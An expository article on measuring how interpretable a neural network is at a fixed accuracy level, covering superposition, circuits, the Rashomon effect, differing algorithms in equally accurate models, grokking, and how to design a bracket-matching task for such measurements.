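# Measuring how interpretable a neural network is once it is accurate enough

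## What it means to interpret a network, and how the measurement is set up

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by working through many examples. The finished network may complete computer code or translate a letter even though nobody, including its developers, can say which steps lead from the input to the output. Interpretability, also called inspectability, is how well a person can work out those steps from the network's internals.

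Formal definitions of interpretability are fairly loose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard, under which someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The second definition suits measurement better, because a prediction can turn out wrong.

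Two networks can be equally accurate while one is far easier to understand. Measuring that difference requires a score for accuracy, which is routine, and a separate score for interpretability.

### Training, loss and accuracy

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the size of the error. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

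A network can lower its loss on the training examples partly by memorising them, so developers compute the average loss on data held back from training. This is the validation loss, and lower is better. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the top-ranked answer is right, is a cruder measure. Suppose two models pick the quotation mark that closes a string in Python code. Both always rank the right mark first, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

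Both scores need only the model's outputs and the right answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that this is true of most common metrics, and infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the metrics leave out. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a difference that such metrics could miss, where two models behave identically but one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

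### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in terms suited to reverse engineering. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector enters the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

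An attention head is a component that moves information from one token's position to another's. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A head matches the second "Aunt" with the first and fetches the word after the first, which makes "Sally" a likely continuation. Separate sets of weights in the head determine where to fetch from and what to carry across.

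A neuron works at a single position. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function that lets positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. The result is the neuron's activation. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and a weight of zero means there is no connection. Neurons are grouped into blocks called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

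Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced the whole mechanism by which these parts close a Python string in a small transformer that they trained at OpenAI. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark more probable.

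### Features, superposition and circuits

The example is simple because each neuron does only one thing. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this is an opening quotation mark". A feature usually does not have a neuron to itself, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which may or may not line up with a neuron. They admit that they have no satisfactory definition of "feature". Defining it as anything a human understands would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had found but chemists had not. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

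Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that, in general, the directions in this kind of model can stay at right angles until there are more features than dimensions, when they have to overlap.

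Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each neighbour appears to be active at cos 72°, or 0.31. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero. But if the two features on either side of a third are active together, the third appears to be active at 0.62 even though it is absent, while the two that are present appear at only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. It also means that a list of what each neuron responds to may be a list of mixtures of features.

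A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common attempt to undo the mixing, is a second network trained to reconstruct an activation vector of N numbers through a hidden layer of M units, where M is larger than N and only a few units may be active at once. On the pentagon, a successful SAE would turn two numbers into five units, one per feature. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the features an SAE recovers *candidate* features. That caution is warranted, because Lee and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE feature for refusing requests, found on text in chat format, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

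A circuit is the part of a network said to carry out one behaviour, drawn as nodes joined by edges. Gao and colleagues define both as finely as possible. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Their string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, partly because they forced most of the model's weights to be exactly zero, a condition known as weight sparsity. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

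Researchers test whether a circuit is responsible for a behavior by ablation, which means replacing an activation with zero, an average or some other value and seeing what changes. Gao and colleagues use the average over the training text. If a neuron's activation usually stays near 5, its information is in the deviations from 5, so setting it to zero would add an abnormal signal as well as remove that information. Researchers can ablate either the circuit or everything outside it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the string-closing circuit still works with the rest of the model removed, and that the model fails without the circuit's few edges.

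### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

Lipton distinguishes two things people mean when they call a model interpretable. The model may be transparent, so a person can see how it works, or it may be opaque but come with a post-hoc explanation, which somebody adds after training.

He describes transparency at three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

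No type of model guarantees any of these properties. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability is fragile too, because the weight that a linear model puts on vaccination when predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether old age and infancy are also among its inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these properties, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

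Post-hoc explanations include heat maps of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, similar past cases, and sentences written by a second model. Their main appeal is that they don't change the original model's accuracy, but they can mislead. In Lipton's example, a text generator trained to imitate human players' explanations of their moves in a game may give plausible reasons that have nothing to do with how the game-playing model chose its moves.

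Lipton calls his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability "not absolute", and SAEs and circuits have features of both. Researchers often apply them to a model that is already trained, but aim to expose its mechanism. It seems fair to count them as transparency when they get the mechanism right and as post-hoc explanations when they do not, so checking them is part of the measurement. They also make only part of a model transparent. A person can simulate nine edges by hand on one narrow task, but nobody can simulate a whole language model that way. Anyone who claims that one network is more interpretable than another should specify which kind of interpretability they mean.

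### Who does the judging

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what they do.

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts experts on the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher counts errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by a human helps.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts lay people on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or see an explanation and an input and say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. They might also say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
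- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people. A formal quantity stands in for interpretability, such as the number of nonzero weights or the depth of a tree.

The last kind is easy to run and repeat, and most measurements on neural networks rely on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and they regard choosing the proxy as the main challenge. Gao and colleagues' main score, the number of edges in a circuit, is of this kind, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To support it, they worked through three circuits by hand, which took roughly one researcher-day each. This is useful evidence, but they had built the models themselves and picked the tasks because the circuits looked simple. Having outsiders predict the model's outputs would be a harder test.

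### The problem as a constraint

With these terms the measurement fits on one line:

minimise C(f) over all f in F, subject to L(f) ≤ τ

F is the class of models under consideration, say all transformers of a certain size, and f is one of them. L(f) is its validation loss. The accuracy threshold τ (tau) is the highest loss that still counts as good enough, and the choice of τ must be justified separately. C(f) is the complexity of the model, a number that should fall as the model gets easier to understand. Requiring L(f) to be at most τ rules out the trivial answer of a network whose weights are all zero, which is easy to understand but does nothing.

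Ordinary training does not solve this problem. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) formulates such training as minimising error alone, and points out that this reveals little about how easy the resulting model is to understand. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) reverses the problem by fixing a limit on complexity and looking for the lowest error within it. Repeating this for every limit traces out a frontier of models for which neither error nor complexity can be reduced without increasing the other.

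Gao and colleagues use the same idea inside a single model. For each task, they prune the network to the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is at most 0.15. For cross-entropy loss, this means a typical probability of about 0.86 on the right answer. They then compare a weight-sparse model with an ordinary dense one of similar overall loss, and the sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller.

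L is easy to compute and τ is a single number, but C is hard to define. Bertsimas and colleagues show why with two decision trees that sort 50 iris flowers into two species by their petals. Both trees have two levels and three splits, and both misclassify two flowers, so they are equally complex by any ordinary count. But the first split of one tree already separates most of the flowers, while the first split of the other leaves a high error that only the later splits reduce. A person reading from the top would find the first tree easier to follow, and counting splits doesn't capture that difference.

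Choosing units is also difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few typical examples. Interpretability can depend on the reader too, and Barbiero and colleagues require a model to be interpretable *for* a particular person or group. An expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that there is no reason to expect a single measure of interpretability, since prediction does not have one either. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) studies how a constraint affects learning and leaves the definition of interpretability to others. That is enough for proving theorems, but an experiment has to use a specific C and show that the choice is reasonable.

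The work then falls into this order:

1. Find out how much validation loss leaves open about a model's internals.
2. Choose a task simple enough to check and complex enough to matter.
3. Set τ, and match the models on loss.
4. Measure the size of the mechanism behind the behaviour.
5. Check that the model really uses that mechanism.
6. Score how well people and language models can describe the parts.
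7. Score the explanation by how well it predicts the model's accuracy.
8. Work out what the more interpretable model costs in accuracy and compute.
9. Test whether the finding carries over to harder tasks and larger models.

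## Why validation loss says little about interpretability

Validation loss depends only on a network's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a linear network with two layers and two hidden values computes y = W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ maps the input x to the hidden values and the matrix W₂ maps those to the output y. We can rotate the hidden values and undo the rotation in the second layer by replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, where R is the rotation and Rᵀ is its reverse. RᵀR cancels out, so the output is still W₂W₁x for every input.

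Suppose R is a rotation of about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The table lists each matrix row by row.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.2, −0.8), (1.6, 0.6) |
| Second layer | (1, 0), (0, 3) | (0.6, 0.8), (−2.4, 1.8) |
| Nonzero weights | 4 | 8 |
| Hidden values for x = (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Output for x = (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
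| Output after setting the first hidden value to zero | (0, 3) | (1.76, 3.96) |

The two networks have the same loss on any data, but the original is much easier to read. Its first output is twice the first input, and its second output is three times the second input. In the rotated network, every weight is nonzero and each hidden value mixes both inputs. Ablating the first hidden value removes only one output in the original network but disturbs both in the rotated one.

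Weight decay, the usual training penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because that sum is 15 in both. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would favour the original, where the sum is 7 rather than 9.8, but ordinary training doesn't include one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such changes as a gauge symmetry and points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. The last row of the table is a small example.

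Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, so the trick no longer works in this simple form. A common choice is ReLU, which acts on each hidden value separately and sets it to zero if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 2), the original hidden values are (1, 2). ReLU doesn't change them, and the output is (1, 6). The rotation turns the hidden values into (−1, 2), ReLU sets the −1 to zero, and the output becomes (1.6, 3.6). The neurons after a ReLU are therefore better candidates for natural units than the hidden values of a linear network.

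Transformers still have this problem because they have large linear parts, including the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the outputs if every matrix that writes to it or reads from it is also rotated, although some normalisation steps interfere with this. More importantly, two nonlinear networks can produce the same outputs by entirely different procedures, and no rotation would turn one procedure into the other.

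### The Rashomon set

Networks do not have to agree exactly for this to matter, since nobody insists on the lowest possible loss. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close enough. In the notation of *Can we Agree?* (2023), it is

R(F, f\*, ε) = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

where f\* is the best model in the class F and ε is the margin. The margin can be a fixed amount or, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, a percentage of the best loss. Both works define the set by training loss, but the same formula works with validation loss. If the accuracy threshold τ equals L(f\*) + ε, the Rashomon set is exactly the set of models that satisfy the constraint L(f) ≤ τ. Looking for the most interpretable accurate model means searching inside this set, and the search is only worthwhile if its members differ.

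Models that fit the same data about equally well usually differ in how they relate the inputs to the output. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. In his main example, a statistician with 30 variables wants the best linear formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such formulas as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. A good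 fit therefore cannot show which model generated the data, as Rudin notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same effect in deep learning. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar held-out performance. Even if one of these predictors has a sound internal structure, the pipeline may return a different one. They trained models repeatedly with small arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed, then ran stress tests for behaviour that ordinary held-out data doesn't cover, such as accuracy on noisy images or on one subgroup of patients. The models' held-out scores matched, but their stress-test results diverged in every application, including medical imaging, language processing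 and predictions from health records.

Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. That shortcut improves held-out accuracy, so any model that minimises the loss will learn it. With underspecification, identically trained models have different defects. Their study measured behaviour, not interpretability, so it is indirect evidence here. But two models that behave differently on unusual inputs must be doing different computations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as typical, with random initial weights and data order producing distinct networks that generalise almost equally well.

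### Different algorithms at the same accuracy

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined such networks in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which wraps around after 59 just as hours wrap around on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They found two procedures for doing this addition, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary 12-hour face, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and 3 o'clock is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which the attention mechanism can do.

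The Pizza algorithm averages the two points to get a point inside the circle. The average of 10 o'clock and 3 o'clock lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza the average falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily, instead of multiplication. The algorithm has trouble with numbers opposite each other, because 1 and 7 average to the exact centre and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by running several copies of the algorithm with the numbers in a different order around each circle.

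The two algorithms leave different traces in the logits, the scores a network gives to each possible answer before turning them into probabilities. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the Clock logit on one circle is

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The Pizza logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network's confidence depend on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score from 0 to 1, which is low if the correct answer's logit depends on that distance. A transformer with normal attention scored 0.85, while one with constant attention scored 0.17. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

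Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. All the networks in this comparison had a validation accuracy of 100%. Many other networks were equally accurate but used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left a detailed analysis of the others to future work.

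These networks match on accuracy but not necessarily on loss. A Pizza network is less confident about nearly opposite inputs, which could raise its loss a little. Still, anyone who checked only the answers would have treated them all as the same.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. The method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the hidden activations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on 600 transformers that recognise whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers implement six known algorithms, and all are at least 96% accurate. The average similarity between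 algorithms that sort the numbers and algorithms that count them was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average similarity was 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier work by other researchers had also found different circuits in the two families, but the same algorithm in Pythia models of very different sizes. Equally accurate models can use different algorithms. Models with different losses can also use the same one, since larger models in a family normally have a lower loss.

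### A mechanism that changes while the loss stays flat

A single network can also change its algorithm during training without visibly affecting the loss. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

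The finished network used the Clock algorithm on five circles, each with its own frequency. Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier stages of training, removed those five frequencies from the logits, and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network was relying on the algorithm at that stage, this loss should be high. If it had memorised the answers, removing a few frequencies should do little harm. They found three phases:

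- **Epochs 0 to 1,400.** The network memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies made little difference.
- **Epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss both stayed flat. But the loss without the five frequencies climbed, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the algorithm.
- **Epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped.

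Someone watching the two ordinary loss curves during those middle 8,000 epochs would have concluded that nothing was happening. The sum of squared weights fell during that time, which showed that the network was changing but not what it was learning.

The plateau depends on the set-up. With enough training data the two losses fall together, and without weight decay or some other regularisation these networks did not grok at all. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the final algorithm before they could measure its growth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically build such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Such measures are therefore hard to use on a network nobody understands yet.

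### Fractured representations behind identical outputs

Test loss did eventually separate the memorising network from the generalising one, because they gave different answers on unseen pairs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs are effectively identical on every input.

Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues took an equivalent layered version of this network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

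Because the only input is a position, they could also draw the activation of each hidden neuron as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's images are a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers. They also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in some meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as having a *fractured entangled representation*, in which it handles one concept in several disconnected places while unrelated concepts interfere with each other.

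A simple rotation, like the one in the example, is unlikely to explain why the trained network looks messier than the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes, and also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In both tests, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its structure. A more complicated redescription might conceivably show that the trained network is just as tidy.

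The study covers only three images and compares ordinary training with an unusual process in which people guided every step, so it cannot show how often two normally trained networks differ this much. It is still very strong evidence that such a difference is possible, because no test of the outputs could reliably tell the two skull networks apart. The evidence for fractured representations in language models is weaker. In three trials each, GPT-3, a model from 2020, always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but always got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. Kumar and colleagues concede that such signs become harder to find in newer models. Gao and colleagues found more direct evidence, a roughly 16-fold gap in circuit size between language models of similar loss.

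### Many explanations for one network

There may be no unique explanation of how a network works, even when its weights are fully known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

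Next they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for ways to map it onto parts of the network that could be running it. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings.

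One possible reason is that the network was not accurate enough. Méloux and colleagues tested this by stopping the training of similar networks at different losses, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶. Lowering the cutoff from 10⁻¹ increased the number of valid circuits and of readings per circuit, but after that neither changed significantly. The number of algorithms that matched the network fell modestly at 10⁻⁵ and below, but the number of mappings per algorithm did not. They found several explanations even for untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

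Network size had a much larger effect. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is not surprising that many readings fit. A richer task should rule out more of them, yet Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Ties for the smallest circuit don't affect a score that measures only that circuit's size, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a particular circuit *is* the mechanism, and getting the loss closer to zero will not resolve it.

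### Whether scale brings interpretability along

These examples show that loss does not determine interpretability, but the two could still be correlated. Kumar and colleagues use the term *representational optimism* for the hope that good internal representations develop by themselves as models grow. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more room for its features and might need less superposition. Another is that models trained on more data make more human-like decisions, perhaps because they rely on features that humans recognise.

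Breiman believed the opposite, that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, in which many trees vote, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. If either view held reliably, loss would be a useful guide to interpretability, though under Breiman's view a lower loss would suggest a less interpretable model.

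In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared the interpretability of nine image classifiers. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units (roughly equivalent to neurons), online participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses.

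The classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants scored around 80% on nearly all of them when the examples were real photographs. A model's accuracy was unrelated to how well people could predict its units. Scores were lower with synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and they seemed to fall as accuracy rose. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

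Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with slightly less extreme images, scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but had little idea how it usually behaves.

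This result is now mostly of historical interest. The models are tiny by current standards, and the method assumes that features line up with single units, so superposition could hide any improvement. Later work on language models still gives little reason to think that scale helps by itself. Sun and Toneva cite a finding that circuits in larger Pythia models need more components even though the algorithm stays the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports interpretability scores that improve with scale, but in models trained specifically to be interpretable.

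Breiman's conflict does not always hold either. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, one can prove that a Rashomon set contains simpler models before finding any. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a rule of thumb: if very different methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and may well include a simple model.

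### What a low loss does establish

A low validation loss rules out some mechanisms, such as pure memorisation of the training examples. Similarly, if a proposed algorithm would get a tenth of the held-out cases wrong and the network gets almost none wrong, the algorithm cannot fully explain the network.

Validation loss cannot distinguish between mechanisms that all work on the held-out data. Stress tests can separate some of them, because two models with the same outputs on ordinary inputs may differ on unusual ones. The skull networks give the same output for every input, so the only way to tell them apart is to look inside or to change a weight or activation and observe the effect.

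One training run yields only one member of the Rashomon set, and Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings or initial weights could lead to a different algorithm. If a researcher trains one network with each of two methods and finds one easier to understand, the difference may come from the random seed. Training several networks with each method and reporting how much the interpretability scores vary within each group is safer. Researchers also need to record the stage of training, since two checkpoints of the same network can have equal losses and different mechanisms.

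## Choosing a task simple enough to check and complex enough to matter

If the task a network is trained on is too simple, a trivial rule meets the accuracy threshold. The least complex model with L(f) ≤ τ is then that rule, and explaining it teaches us nothing. A network trained on a very complex task, such as summarising legal contracts, presumably has an interesting mechanism, but researchers don't know what a correct explanation of it would look like, so they can't catch a wrong one.

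### Balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if all its brackets can be paired off, each opening bracket with a later closing one, as in `(()())`. The standard check keeps a running depth, which starts at zero, rises by 1 at each `(` and falls by 1 at each `)`. The string is balanced if the depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. In `(()())` the depth goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. In `())(()` it goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so that string is unbalanced even though it has three brackets of each kind.

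Only 5 of the 64 possible strings of six parentheses are balanced. A network that always answers "no" is therefore right on the other 59, or 92% of strings, and would pass an accuracy threshold of 90% while ignoring its input. A threshold on loss has the same problem. A network that gives every string a 5/64 chance of being balanced has a cross-entropy loss of 0.27, far below the 0.69 it would have if it gave every string a 50% chance.

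A better rule is to answer "yes" when the two brackets appear equally often. They do in 20 of the 64 strings, but 15 of those are unbalanced, so the rule scores only 77%, which is lower than "always no" even though it captures more of the task.

The obvious repair is to change the mix of strings. Suppose half the test strings are balanced and the other half come from the 15 that have equal counts but are unbalanced. Both rules now do no better than chance. Other shortcuts, however, do much better than before:

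| Rule | All 64 strings | Half balanced, half unbalanced with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 92% | 50% |
| "Yes" if the counts are equal | 77% | 50% |
| "Yes" if the string starts with `(` | 58% | 83% |
| "Yes" if it starts with `(` and ends with `)` | 83% | 97% |
| Running depth | 100% | 100% |

Of the 15 unbalanced strings, `())(()` is the only one that starts with `(` and ends with `)`. A network that uses only the first and last characters would therefore pass a 95% accuracy threshold.

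The unbalanced strings should match the balanced ones in their first and last characters as well as in their counts. Only one unbalanced string of length 6 meets these conditions, so the strings also have to be longer. Even so, the accuracy of some shortcuts falls slowly with length. For example, a rule could reject any string that starts with `())` or ends with `(()`. If half the test strings are balanced and half are matched unbalanced strings, this rule is always right at length 6, 93% accurate at length 10 and still 76% accurate at length 40.

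Longer strings also make memorisation harder. The resampled test at length 6 contains only 20 different strings, which a network could memorise, whereas there are about 6.6 billion balanced strings of length 40. Longer strings still need resampling, because balanced strings become rarer as length increases. On evenly drawn strings of length 20, always answering "no" scores 98%.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers with one to three layers on this task, using strings of up to 40 brackets. They left out every unbalanced string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so that counting the brackets and checking their nesting would always give the same answer. Every network reached a validation accuracy of at least 99%.

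The networks' answers on the omitted strings then showed which rule each had learned. One cluster of networks classified nearly all of these strings as balanced, as counting would, and another mostly rejected them. A small third cluster judged them by the first bracket alone. That rule gets only half of the ordinary unbalanced strings right, so these networks must have done something better on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. No one-layer network learned to check the nesting.

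Whether to include the omitted strings in the validation set depends on the purpose of the experiment. If they are included, the accuracy threshold rules out networks that only count. If they are kept for later, the researcher gets a set of equally accurate networks that use different, known rules, and can test whether an interpretation predicts which rule each network uses. Li and colleagues did this with attention heads that track where the depth falls below zero. Networks whose heads did so on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the omitted ones. But when the researchers made all attention uniform, networks with the more common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely, so the heads were a good predictor of the rule but not the mechanism behind it.

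### What makes a task suitable

The bracket task has a known algorithm that anyone can run by hand, which is the most important requirement. It is enough that a researcher can propose an algorithm and test it on as many inputs as they like. Even when a task has a known algorithm, the network may use a different one, as Li and colleagues' counting networks show.

No shortcut should pass the threshold. To check this, one can write down the simplest rules one can think of and score them on the actual validation set, as in the table. People will miss some shortcuts, so it also helps to train a network too weak to run the full algorithm. If a one-layer transformer passes and the intended algorithm seems to need two layers, the data probably contains a shortcut.

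The task's difficulty should be adjustable, so that researchers can find the point at which a method stops working. Bracket matching can be made harder, for example, by using longer strings or more types of bracket. With both round and curly brackets, `({)}` passes a separate depth check for each type but is still wrong, because the pairs overlap. To catch this, the network has to keep track of the most recent bracket still open.

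The task should also have more than one plausible solution, so that equally accurate networks can differ in interpretability. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives evidence that bracket matching meets this requirement. Transformers that handled several bracket types almost perfectly typically did not focus their attention on the last unmatched opening bracket, where a programmer would expect it to go. The paper's theory predicts that even uniform attention can be enough.

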